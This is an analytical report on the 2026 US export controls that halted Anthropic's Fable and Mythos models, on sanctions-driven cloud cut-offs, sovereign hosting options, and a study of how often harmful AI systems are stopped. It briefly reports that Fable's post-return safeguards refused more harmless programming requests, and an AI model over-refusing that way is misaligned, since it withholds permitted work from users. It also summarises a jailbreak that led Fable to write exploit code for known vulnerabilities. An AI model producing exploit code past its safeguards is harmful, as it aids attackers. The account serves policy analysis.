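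The clause they agreed on prevents officials from using that section of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but it leaves their powers under other laws intact. Lutnick relied on export law, so his letter did not breach the clause, although a compulsory licence for a newly released model is very close to what the clause describes.

At the July hearing, a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the order. Participation is not fully voluntary if a developer can expect an export letter for declining.

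At the government's request, OpenAI limited the 26 June release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. OpenAI apparently did not receive a letter like Anthropic's, and it called the arrangement a short-term step.

### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that somebody found a *jailbreak*, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how serious it was and whether Anthropic refused to deal with it.

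David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the government's account. He said a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. In his view, the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety", and the export letter was a last resort. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness", according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

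An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) also said that Anthropic had declined to pause the release, but gave a different condition for ending the ban. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national-security systems, which might take a few weeks. If that was the real condition, no fix by Anthropic would have ended the ban.

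According to Anthropic, the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable found a few minor, known vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

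These tests are good evidence that the reported jailbreak gave attackers little they could not already get elsewhere. A foreign intelligence service that lost Fable could have used Kimi for the same work, and no order to Anthropic would have stopped it. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts urged Lutnick to lift the restrictions. The tests don't show what else the technique might have unlocked if someone had pushed it further. The government has published no evidence of this, though Kessler said the decision rested on an official evaluation of the risks.

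Anthropic's claim that it acted responsibly is harder to judge. It did not mention an earlier request to pause or repair the model in either of its statements, so it has not directly answered the charge that it refused one. Less than three weeks after the letter, it had a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. A repair was therefore possible, although the new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming.

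Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Hegseth, the defence secretary behind the supply-chain designation, publicly celebrated the letter. Both make it easier to suspect that hostility towards the company played a part, but they do not prove that Lutnick or BIS shared Hegseth's motives.

### Amazon's part

Anthropic has confirmed that the report came from researchers at Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that, before the letter, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House about the safeguards. At the House hearing, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said.

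Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and sells Claude, so it stood to lose money from a shutdown. That makes it less likely that Amazon exaggerated the flaw to hurt Anthropic. Amazon may not have expected the government to go so far. After the letter, it helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence, and it is now working with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks.

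Amazon's report had a much wider effect on Fable than Amazon could have had as a cloud host. It could presumably have stopped offering Fable on Bedrock, but customers could then have moved to Google's or Microsoft's cloud, or to Anthropic directly. Once the government acted on the report, Fable went offline on all of these services.

### From a partial order to a total halt

Lutnick's letter allowed Anthropic to keep serving Americans in the US, but Anthropic would have had to identify them. An IP address shows roughly where a user is, but the order also covered foreigners living in the US. An American company's account might also be used by foreign employees. Anthropic could have started checking passports, but that would have taken time, and each mistake could have counted as an illegal export.

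It is unclear whether the government wanted a complete shutdown. Export law gives it no obvious power to stop Americans from using an American product at home, but the official who spoke to Axios about keeping the model locked down did not seem troubled by the shutdown's wider effect.

The government needed Anthropic to switch the models off. Anthropic ran Fable as an online service and could withdraw it within hours. The same letter would have had much less effect on Claude Gov on the Pentagon's own systems, which Anthropic could not reach, or on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

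Lutnick's second letter solved the sorting problem by exempting the organisations named in an annex, all their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic then had to check only whether a customer was on the list. If the first letter had worked the same way, Anthropic could presumably have kept Mythos running for its existing partners from the start, since they were few and it knew who they were.

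### The conditions of return

Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had made significant progress and had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". He reserved the right to change the scope of the controls, and to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A hospital or power company on the list could therefore lose Mythos again without having done anything wrong.

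The letter of 30 June went further. Lutnick wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). On the same day, Anthropic announced several commitments to the government:

- earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before release
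- prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research
- work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and neither side has said that the controls were lifted in exchange for them. But Anthropic was negotiating while its best products were offline and it was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had good reason to offer more than it otherwise would have. Fable also refused more requests after it returned than it had before. By using a power to halt a model, the government had got the model's behaviour changed without having to show that it could order the change directly.

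### Customers and allied governments

Legion LegalTech, a US company whose programmers work in Canada, sued the government on 23 June. It had built its product on Fable and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to Business Today (2026). Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). That right would have been of little use against Anthropic, because its standard terms let it cut off a customer when the law forbids supply.

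Legion argued instead that the directive exceeded the government's powers and that Fable's output was protected "informational material". These are serious arguments, but Lutnick withdrew the requirement a week after Legion filed its complaint. Courts usually decline to rule on an order that is no longer in force, so the court may never decide whether remote use is an export.

Operators outside the US had even less say. The licensing procedure applied to Anthropic and gave customers no way to object or ask for an exception. The letter reached Anthropic shortly before midnight in Madrid, so if the Spanish hospital group had been using Fable to book its operating theatres, the agent could have stopped before the Saturday shift. The group's best option would have been to switch to an older Claude model, which the order did not affect. It could have switched quickly if its staff had already tested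 one.

The licence requirement applied to every foreign country, including allies such as the UK, whose AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. Axios reported that losing the models had stunted US allies' cyber capabilities. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory".

The partial return on 26 June favoured American organisations. Allies that had used Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own networks had to wait while US companies resumed the same work. When the licence requirement ended on 30 June, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the US government on when its international partners could use Mythos again.

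## Vendor cut-offs across borders and the protection local hosting gives

Foreign customers had lost American services before the June 2026 order took Fable and Mythos offline worldwide. Most of these cases involved email and cloud storage, but the vendors also sell AI under similar contracts and the same laws.

| Customer | Who decided | Ground | Speed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, 2025 | Disputed: Microsoft or the court | US sanctions on him | Within about three months | He moved to a Swiss email provider |
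| Nayara Energy, India, 2025 | Microsoft | EU sanctions | Within ten days | Microsoft restored service just before a court hearing |
| Israeli military unit, 2025 | Microsoft | Terms of service | Seven weeks after a press report | The unit had apparently already moved its data |
| Companies under Chinese ownership, 2025 | Anthropic | Terms of service | Announced on 4 September | No sign that Anthropic has lifted the bar |
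| Autistici/Inventati, Italy, 2026 | US State Department, then its suppliers | US terrorism sanctions | Days | It closed |
| The International Criminal Court itself, 2026 | US State Department | US sanctions on the court | Most permitted dealings end in April 2027 | Cloud services continue for now |

### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague tries people accused of war crimes and similar offences. In November 2024, it issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister and former defence minister. The US, which is not a member, sanctioned the court's prosecutor, Karim Khan, in February 2025. *Life under sanctions* recounts an Associated Press report from that May that Khan had lost his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

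Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had neither ended nor suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. That could be true even if Microsoft had closed one person's account. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told British MPs in February 2026 that the ICC itself decided to cut Khan off in response to the sanctions, and that every organisation can switch its own users on and off. But when an MP said that Microsoft "had to follow" the sanctions and Khan lost his account as a result, Milward began his answer with "We did". It is unclear from the transcript what he was conceding.

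The two accounts are compatible if an administrator at the court disabled Khan's email because Microsoft could not lawfully keep serving him. He would have lost his email whoever disabled it, but the rest of the court kept its service. An operator with one sanctioned employee may be able to keep the service running for everyone else by removing that person's access itself.

On 9 October 2026, the US sanctioned the whole International Criminal Court. National Law Review's *U.S. Sanctions the International Criminal Court Itself* explains that Americans and US companies may no longer deal with the court unless an exemption or licence applies. The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, issued several licences at the same time. The broadest covers the court's ordinary operations and contracts until 7 April 2027. Another, with no end date, covers internet services, enterprise software, data storage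 and related cloud services.

The US could therefore have stopped American companies from supplying the court's computing, but chose not to. Peter Harrell, a visiting scholar at Georgetown, believes the government wanted to avoid strengthening the European case for buying local technology, according to Cybernews' *US sanctions on the ICC strengthen the case for European tech sovereignty*. OFAC can change or withdraw the licence, so the court can't rely on it lasting.

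The software licence would probably cover an AI assistant inside an ordinary document system. It doesn't authorise anything that separately needs an export licence, so it would not have given the court access to Fable in June. It also excludes people the US has sanctioned individually. One of them, Kimberly Prost, a Canadian judge at the court, has lost access to Amazon and Google services, including Amazon's voice assistant.

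### Whom sanctions bind

US sanctions mainly bind US citizens and residents, companies organised under US law, and anyone acting inside the country. They still apply to an American cloud host at its data centre in Madrid, because the US can punish the company for what it does there. A European subsidiary is usually a separate company, and most US sanctions programmes don't bind it directly. But it may be unable to serve a sanctioned customer without software, staff or payments from its American parent.

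A customer can also come under sanctions without appearing on any list. If sanctioned parties together own at least 50% of a company, OFAC treats that company as sanctioned too. A hospital group could therefore lose its AI agent because of a change in its shareholders.

Foreign companies often comply with US sanctions even when US law doesn't directly require them to. A foreign company can be liable for causing an American one to break sanctions, and the US may sanction it for supporting someone already on the sanctions list. In August 2026, the State Department designated Autistici/Inventati, an Italian collective that hosted websites and email for activists, as a terrorist group, though Italy had not. Cybernews reports that the collective lost its PayPal account, its internet domain and its account with an Italian bank, and announced days later that it was closing. Avoiding American cloud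 providers would not have protected its Italian bank account.

OFAC sometimes allows time to wind down dealings with sanctioned people. For one group sanctioned over the ICC on 18 August 2026, *General License No. 12* (2026) permitted wind-down transactions until 17 September. A month is enough to export records and switch to a tested substitute, but not to choose and install a new hospital system.

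### Nayara and the Delhi High Court

The EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, on 18 July 2025. Within ten days, Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), Nayara complained that it could not access its own data even though it had fully paid for its licences. It turned to Rediff, an Indian email provider, and sued Microsoft.

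Microsoft restored Nayara's email, Teams and other services on 30 July, just before the hearing, according to The Week's *Microsoft restores services to Nayara ahead of HC hearing* (2025). The court then disposed of the petition. Nayara called this a decision in its favour, according to WorldECR's *Indian court rules for sanctioned refiner in Microsoft services dispute* (2025). Because Microsoft had already restored the services, the case is weak evidence of what Indian law requires.

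WorldECR's *EU-sanctioned Indian refiner sues Microsoft over service suspension* (2025) quotes Nayara's argument that Microsoft had relied only on its own "unilateral interpretation" of the EU sanctions. EU sanctions apply to companies formed in the EU and to business done there, so they bind Microsoft's Irish subsidiary but don't obviously forbid its American parent from serving a customer in India. Microsoft may have worried that European staff or subsidiaries were involved in providing the service.

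The US, Microsoft's home jurisdiction, had not ordered this cut-off, and the company has a large business in India to protect. Both facts probably made it easier for Microsoft to restore Nayara's email. If the US had imposed the sanctions, restoring it could have exposed Microsoft to prosecution at home, and the threat of a hearing in Delhi would have mattered much less.

### Cut-offs that no government ordered

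On 6 August 2025, the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September, Brad Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled some of the unit's cloud storage and AI services, because Microsoft's terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians. Other work for Israel, including cybersecurity, continued.

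Smith said that Microsoft did not look at the customer's content. It checked its own records, such as accounts and internal messages, and found evidence that the unit used AI services and storage in the Netherlands. He admitted that the *Guardian*'s sources knew things Microsoft could not see. A cloud host that respects its customers' privacy may therefore learn about a forbidden use from press reports.

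The review also gave the unit time to move its recordings. Within days of the article, the unit appears to have moved them out of the Netherlands, and it planned to put them on AWS, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Microsoft could halt its own services, but it did not take custody of the recordings and could not stop the unit from analysing them elsewhere. The Netherlands, where the recordings had been hosted, played no evident part in Microsoft's decision.

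Anthropic cut off customers according to who owned them. It already refused to serve customers in China, but Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) barred organisations controlled by companies from China and other unsupported regions, including any more than 50% owned by such companies, wherever they operate. Anthropic's reasons were that China can compel its companies to share data or help its intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude to improve rival models.

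A German manufacturer with a Chinese majority owner could therefore lose Claude even if its staff, servers and customers were all in Germany. No German or US authority would need to find that it had done anything wrong. Anthropic would first have to discover who owned it, which is difficult when shares are held through several holding companies. Individuals can avoid a geographical block more easily. RTÉ reports that some people in China reach American chatbots through VPNs, which disguise a user's location.

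### The CLOUD Act

Governments also use a vendor's home jurisdiction to obtain data. In 2013, US investigators served Microsoft with a warrant for emails stored in Dublin. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and an appeals court agreed in 2016 that the warrant did not cover emails stored in Ireland. Congress changed the law in 2018, before the Supreme Court could decide the case.

The CLOUD Act requires a provider under US jurisdiction to preserve or disclose data within its "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the US. Investigators still need a warrant or other valid legal process. The test is who controls the data, so an American company can't defeat a warrant by storing files in Frankfurt. The Act may also cover data held by a European subsidiary if the parent has the legal right or practical ability to obtain it.

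The Act could give investigators a copy of an agent's logs and instructions, and presumably of a customer's fine-tuned model, since that is also a file in the customer's account. It doesn't authorise anyone to shut down a system, so the original would keep running, and the operator might not find out about the copying for months if a judge had ordered the provider to keep it secret.

A provider can ask a US judge to cancel a demand that conflicts with foreign law, but the Act's procedure for this applies only to countries that have signed an agreement with the US. The UK and Australia have signed one. The EU opened negotiations in 2019 but had not finished them by 2025, so a provider with EU data would have to rely on the courts' general willingness to consider foreign law. In June 2025, Microsoft's legal director in France told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that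 US authorities would never obtain French data without France's consent.

Encryption gives some protection if only the customer has the key. It works well for stored backups but less well for AI, because a model normally has to process readable text. It does not protect against a shutdown.

### European limits on foreign orders

Two provisions of EU law restrict what data a provider may hand over to foreign authorities, but neither prohibits the provider from cutting off a customer's service. Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a foreign court's order to transfer personal data has no force by itself unless an international agreement supports it, though the provider may have another lawful ground for the transfer. Article 32 of the Data Act requires cloud providers to take measures against foreign government access to non-personal data in the EU where that access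 would break European law.

The EU's Blocking Statute of 1996 addresses cut-offs by forbidding EU companies to comply with a list of foreign sanctions laws, mainly US measures against Cuba and Iran. A victim can claim damages, and a company that would suffer serious harm by disobeying the foreign law can ask the European Commission for permission to obey it.

The main court case on the statute arose in 2018, when Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the German branch of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. Telekom's parent group earned about half its revenue in the US. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the statute applies even if no US official has ordered the company to act. If the evidence suggests that the company cancelled because of the sanctions, it must prove that it had another reason. But a court must consider whether keeping the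 contract in force would cost the company too much.

The Commission has not added the ICC sanctions to the list in the EU's blocking statute. Social Europe's *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump* says it could do so without a positive vote from the member states or the European Parliament. The article argues that the statute could work better for the court than it did for Iran, because a caterer or electricity company in The Hague has much less to lose in the US than a bank. This argument is convincing for caterers but fails for the court's cloud host if that host is American. IO+'s *New U.S. sanctions against the ICC threaten European sovereignty* (2026) points out that even for European banks, a fine at home rarely outweighs what the US could do to them.

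On 4 December 2026, the EU's justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, declined to say whether the Commission would use the statute. *EU Comission prepares for all scenarios to protect ICC amid US sanctions* (News, 2026) reports that he preferred to continue diplomatic talks. The Commission has published a notice reassuring European companies that they should keep serving the court, but the notice doesn't protect them from US penalties.

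The sanctions are also being challenged in the US. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) says that the organisation and three others sued on 11 August to have all the sanctions struck down.

### The hospital group between two laws

Suppose the Spanish hospital group also treats ICC staff at a clinic in The Hague, and keeps treating them after the broad US licence expires in April 2027. The US then sanctions the group for supporting the court. In this scenario, the Commission has already added the ICC sanctions to the Blocking Statute.

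The American parents of AWS and Anthropic must now stop serving the group. The licence for the court's software doesn't cover other sanctioned organisations. But the group's contracts are with the two companies' European subsidiaries, and the Blocking Statute forbids those subsidiaries to comply with the US sanctions. OFAC could end the conflict by licensing the service, or the Commission could do so by allowing the subsidiaries to stop serving the group.

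If neither did so, the group could ask a Spanish court for an urgent order. AWS would point to its contractual right to terminate at a government's request. Under the Bank Melli ruling, the group could answer that AWS was really complying with sanctions that EU law forbids it to follow, and AWS would find that hard to deny. AWS's best defence would be that continuing the service would cause it disproportionate harm in the US.

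The penalties give companies more reason to comply with US sanctions than with the Blocking Statute. A person who wilfully breaks the sanctions can face up to 20 years in prison, while Spain's maximum fine for breaching the statute is about €600,000. The Spanish court could order AWS to pay damages and enforce the order against its data centres in Aragón, but it could not easily make engineers in Seattle maintain the service or Anthropic keep supplying Claude. The agent would probably stop working, and the group might receive compensation years later.

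American prosecutors might also serve AWS with a warrant for the agent's logs. The risks to AWS are more evenly balanced here, because unlawfully transferring patients' data can bring a GDPR fine of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. AWS would have good reason to fight the warrant or negotiate a narrower one, so European law currently protects the hospital's records much better than its service.

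### Sovereign clouds run by US companies

Vendors and governments offer several arrangements that are meant to reduce this dependence.

| Arrangement | US order to stop service | US warrant for data | Seizure by the hosting jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereign cloud with a US owner | Still binds the parent, but is harder to carry out | Possible if the parent controls the data | Possible |
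| Locally owned cloud running licensed software | Ends updates, and perhaps the licence | Usually no reach unless the local company does business in the US | Possible |
| Open-weight model on the operator's own machines | No direct effect on the existing copy | No US provider to serve | Possible |
| Data embassy | Depends on the supplier | Depends on the supplier | Forbidden by treaty |

A *sovereign cloud* is a cloud service designed to keep data and operations under local control. AWS opened one in Brandenburg, Germany, in January 2026. It is separate from AWS's other regions, and German companies and EU-based staff run it. It is meant to keep working if it loses its connection to the rest of the world, and some of those staff have a copy of the source code they would need to maintain it.

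This makes a remote shutdown from the US much harder, but Amazon still owns the German companies, and the US could order it to make them shut down the service. The German managers might refuse, as managers at Nexperia's Chinese factory refused instructions from the Dutch head office. The Chinese managers had their government's support, and the German managers would need similar support. Even then, Amazon could stop supplying new software.

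Microsoft has promised European governments that it would challenge in court any order to suspend its cloud services in Europe. It also said in 2025 that it would keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and give European partners the right to use them if necessary. Milward told MPs that Microsoft would defend its government customers in US courts, and that Azure Local, a version installed at customers' own sites, can run disconnected "over a period of time" for some kinds of work.

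These promises are useful, especially against an order of doubtful legality such as the one on Fable, which Anthropic obeyed the same day. But a lawsuit doesn't suspend an order unless a judge agrees, and a company that loses has to obey. Microsoft's backup code would also be of little use to an operator that needed another developer's model, unless the partners had its weights and permission to run them.

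### Locally owned clouds

A local company can run American software on its own machines. In France, S3NS, controlled by the defence company Thales, does this with Google's cloud software, and Bleu, owned by Orange and Capgemini, does it with Microsoft's. France's strictest cloud certificate, SecNumCloud, caps any single non-EU shareholder at 24% of a provider and all non-EU shareholders together at 39%.

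A US order could not make Thales's staff turn off a server, but it could make Google stop sending updates and answering technical questions. US export law also still applies to American software after it leaves the country, so the US could try to forbid its use for particular customers. S3NS would then have to choose between serving those customers and keeping Google as its supplier.

An AI service depends on additional suppliers. In 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector. OpenAI's models would run on a cloud that is owned by an SAP subsidiary and uses Microsoft's technology. A German ministry would have a German contractor and German servers, but it would depend on US companies for the model (OpenAI), the cloud software (Microsoft) and, most likely, the chips (Nvidia).

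The contract for such a service should therefore specify whether the local company holds the weights, whether it may keep running them after the developer withdraws, and whether the model must contact the developer's servers to start. If it must, local ownership of the building gives little protection.

### Open-weight models on local machines

In response to its email trouble, the ICC decided in October 2025 to replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. Benjamin Thorne, a legal scholar, warned in the University of Reading's *ICC's Microsoft break is significant break from US tech* (2025) that a critical weakness might remain in Project Harmony, the court's platform for managing evidence. Moving years of video, documents and witness files is much harder than replacing a word processor.

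An open-weight model gives an operator similar independence for AI. If the hospital group already has an Apache-licensed model on its own servers, US sanctions don't stop that copy from running, and AWS has nothing to suspend. But NEPIC's *Kill switches in artificial intelligence*, an article by a law firm, points out that hosting a model in the UK does not by itself prevent a shutdown, because the vendor can still connect to a data centre there.

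An operator that hosts a model locally gives up some quality and has to install security fixes, test the model and replace broken machines. The loss of quality may be small for routine tasks. CEPA, a think tank, predicted in mid-2026 that Chinese systems would probably match Fable within months, and Chinese developers publish many of their models' weights. But those developers may stop publishing them, and a hospital may not trust a Chinese model with referral letters.

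Local ownership also doesn't limit the powers of the jurisdiction where the servers are hosted. Spanish police with a warrant could seize the group's servers, and there would be no foreign host to object.

### Data embassies

A *data embassy* is meant to prevent that kind of seizure. It is a set of servers that one state keeps in another, under a treaty that protects them much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. Estonia signed the first such treaty with Luxembourg in 2017 so that copies of its most important records, including the population and land registers, would survive a cyberattack or invasion at home.

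Estonia's servers are in a data centre owned by the Luxembourg government. Luxembourg's officials may not enter Estonia's part without permission, and the equipment and data are immune from search, requisition and seizure. The two countries wrote a special treaty because the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations was not designed for server rooms without diplomats.

The treaty protects Estonia against Luxembourg, but it does not bind a software company in California. If Estonia ran a licensed American model in Luxembourg, the developer could still withdraw updates, and a US order could stop any part that depended on American servers. A private hospital group could not sign such a treaty, but Spain could keep a copy of the group's system in a Spanish data embassy.

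Gulf states have tried to attract foreign data with similar ideas. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that places data stored by foreign customers in Bahraini data centres under the laws and courts of the customer's own country. This is wider than Estonia's arrangement because it can cover companies, but Bahrain could change its law unilaterally, whereas Luxembourg is bound by a treaty.

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia published a draft Global AI Hub Law that set out three options. A foreign government could have a data centre for its own use, with immunities set by treaty. A company could operate a data centre under a foreign state's law, with that state's agreement. A Saudi provider could host foreign customers' data under the law of a state that Saudi Arabia had approved. The United Arab Emirates has relied more on bilateral agreements, and discussed "virtual data embassies" with France in 2025.

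None of these laws would protect a data centre from military attack. Iran struck AWS's Gulf data centres in March 2026 regardless of whose law governed the data inside.

### American chips in the Gulf

Since 2023, the US has required licences to export advanced AI chips to the Gulf, and it uses the licences to set conditions on data centres there. In November 2025, the Commerce Department allowed G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed one, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell GB300 chips each. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

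American companies will also run much of the capacity themselves. Abu Dhabi is building a campus planned to reach five gigawatts, and a preliminary agreement in 2025 reportedly reserved about four-fifths of the chips for US companies. The US can use the same methods on that share as anywhere else, because the cloud hosts' home jurisdiction is the US.

The US has less direct control over chips that G42 or Humain owns. The Commerce Department can suspend or revoke a licence without notice, which stops further deliveries. The licence conditions still apply to chips already delivered, and moving them to another country or owner may need new permission. If someone breaks the export rules, US law bars anyone who knows about it from using, selling or servicing the chips. Nvidia and most other suppliers would then stop supporting them.

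The chips would still work unless they have remote control built in. An Emirati company willing to defy the US could keep running a model on them, but would get no spare parts or new chips, and might lose access to American banks. This would strongly deter a company that plans to expand every year. It would matter less in a war, when a government might care only about the next six months.

The department's November 2026 rule on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres tightens this control by affecting which customers the owner may serve. Suppose a European ministry placed a model in a Saudi data embassy. Saudi Arabia might promise not to touch the servers, but the chips would remain under US export law, and a US condition could restrict who used them.

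### Updates, support and licences

Milward told MPs that the US had little reason to cut off an ally, because technology is one of its greatest exports. Charlie Maynard, one of the MPs, objected that the US government has more power over Microsoft than anyone else does. Milward replied that Microsoft would soon have no business if it willingly cut off customers. There is evidence for both views. The US let the ICC keep its cloud services in October, but in June it had cut off its closest allies' access to Fable without warning. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, reportedly told diplomats in July to argue against talk of a "kill switch", which suggests the government knows how much business such fears could cost.

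Local hosting is most useful if the operator can keep the system running without the vendor. How long this is possible varies widely. A hosted model stops within minutes of the operator losing its account. Google's connected on-premises product stops after about half an hour without its internet link. A licensed system that needs no connection can run until its licence key or security certificate expires, which might take a year.

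An open-weight model's weights do not wear out, so a model that books operating theatres well this year will probably do so next year. The system around it needs more upkeep, because attackers find flaws in operating systems and databases, the booking system changes, and chips fail. An operator with a few spare machines and two capable engineers could keep it running for years, while one that depends on a foreign supplier for every repair might manage for weeks.

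The need for updates is therefore a weak objection to local hosting as a fallback, but a stronger one to relying on it permanently. A hospital doesn't need the newest model to get through a month without Claude. But a defence ministry that has to match an enemy's systems can't go as long without updates, and would still want access to American chips and models.

The cheapest useful step for the hospital group is to disconnect its fallback model from the internet for a weekend, leaving only the link to the booking system, to find out which licence checks, passwords and outside services it had forgotten about.

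## How often harmful AI systems are stopped, and by whom

The cut-offs of Fable, Nayara and the International Criminal Court's prosecutor became known partly because they were unusual. Perez studied about 1,400 reported incidents to find out what usually happens when an AI system causes harm. Nothing stopped the system in roughly 80% of the incidents he kept for analysis.

### How Perez coded the incidents

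The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalogue. Each entry describes an alleged harm, or near harm, that would not have happened without an AI system. Perez started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to May 2026. He used 80 to develop his coding rules and removed 187 others in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports on each incident without seeing each other's answers. They recorded what, if anything, had stopped the system. If nothing had, they recorded whether a stop was available but unused, possible but absent, or impossible even in principle. For absent stops, Perez also recorded whether the technology was missing, or the legal or institutional authority to make someone use existing technology.

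He decided some of the models' disagreements himself and settled most of the others with fixed rules. When a case was still too close to call, he chose the answer that weakened his own argument, such as counting a doubtful stop as a stop. He set the categories before the models began coding the 1,400 incidents, but registered the rules for disagreements only after previewing 200 of them.

### Who stopped the systems

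Of the 1,213 incidents, 972 involved no stop. In the other 241, an institution usually intervened.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own decision | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its launch in 2016, after it began producing racist posts. In 2019, the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software had contributed to two fatal crashes. In 2022, a Brazilian court ordered São Paulo's metro to halt its facial-recognition system. Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human rights law, and the rest on private claims such as contract.

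Platforms and cloud providers together stopped fewer than 3% of the harmful AI systems, so cloud hosts seldom use their power to stop them. The figure for technical cut-offs is probably too low, because a cut-off that works before anyone is hurt rarely makes the news.

Stops are also hard to distinguish from reactions that come after the harm is over. Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Perez counts this as a stop. In 2016, a Silicon Valley shopping mall withdrew its security robots within days of one hitting a small child. Perez counts no stop there because the harm was already over, but that was also true in Arizona. The share of incidents without a stop would rise if neither case counted as a stop and fall if both did.

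### What was missing

In 340 of the 972 incidents in which the system was not stopped, a way to stop it was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a way to stop it could have existed but did not. Authority was missing in 506 of these and technical means in 126. The table divides these 632 incidents in two ways, by the kind of harm and by how independently the system acted.

| | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
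|---|---|---|
| **Kind of harm** | | |
| Economic | 128 | 11 |
| Societal | 129 | 14 |
| Informational | 236 | 50 |
| Physical | 13 | 51 |
| **Type of system** | | |
| Non-agentic | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a human decision | 34 | 25 |
| Agentic | 5 | 30 |

Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little supervision. This definition includes self-driving cars but not automatic emergency braking.

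Perez's example of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts used it in bail and sentencing decisions for years, even after journalists and litigants had documented its errors and racial skew. Stopping it would have been technically trivial, since a judge only had to ignore the score, but according to Perez no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw it.

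The Wisconsin Supreme Court heard a challenge to COMPAS in 2016 and let judges keep using it, with some cautions. The court could have stopped its use in Wisconsin sentencing, so the case seems closer to an available stop that nobody used. Perez admits that the line between unused and missing authority is hard to draw when an operator could switch off its own system but nobody could force it to, and the two models' labels differed on this point in 273 incidents. "Authority missing" therefore often means that an outsider could not overrule the people in charge.

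The mall robot is an example of missing technology. It knocked into the child, causing a scrape and some bruising, and resumed its patrol once the path was clear. The mall had the right to switch it off, but Perez says the robot lacked hazard detection good enough to stop it in real time. He gives the same explanation for a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, in which Autopilot did not distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky.

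Both machines had an off switch, but nobody had a way to notice the danger in time. The same is probably true of many of the other technical gaps. Eighteen of the 51 technical gaps in physical harm involved chatbots and similar systems, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice. Their developers could presumably have shut them down, but had no reliable way to recognise a dangerous conversation while it was happening.

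Agentic systems were the most likely to be stopped: 32% were, compared with 23% of systems that assist a human decision and 18% of non-agentic ones. Perez cannot tell whether this is because agentic systems are riskier or because people are warier of them. Permits may also matter, because a regulator can suspend a driverless-car company's permission to test, as California did to Pony.ai in 2021.

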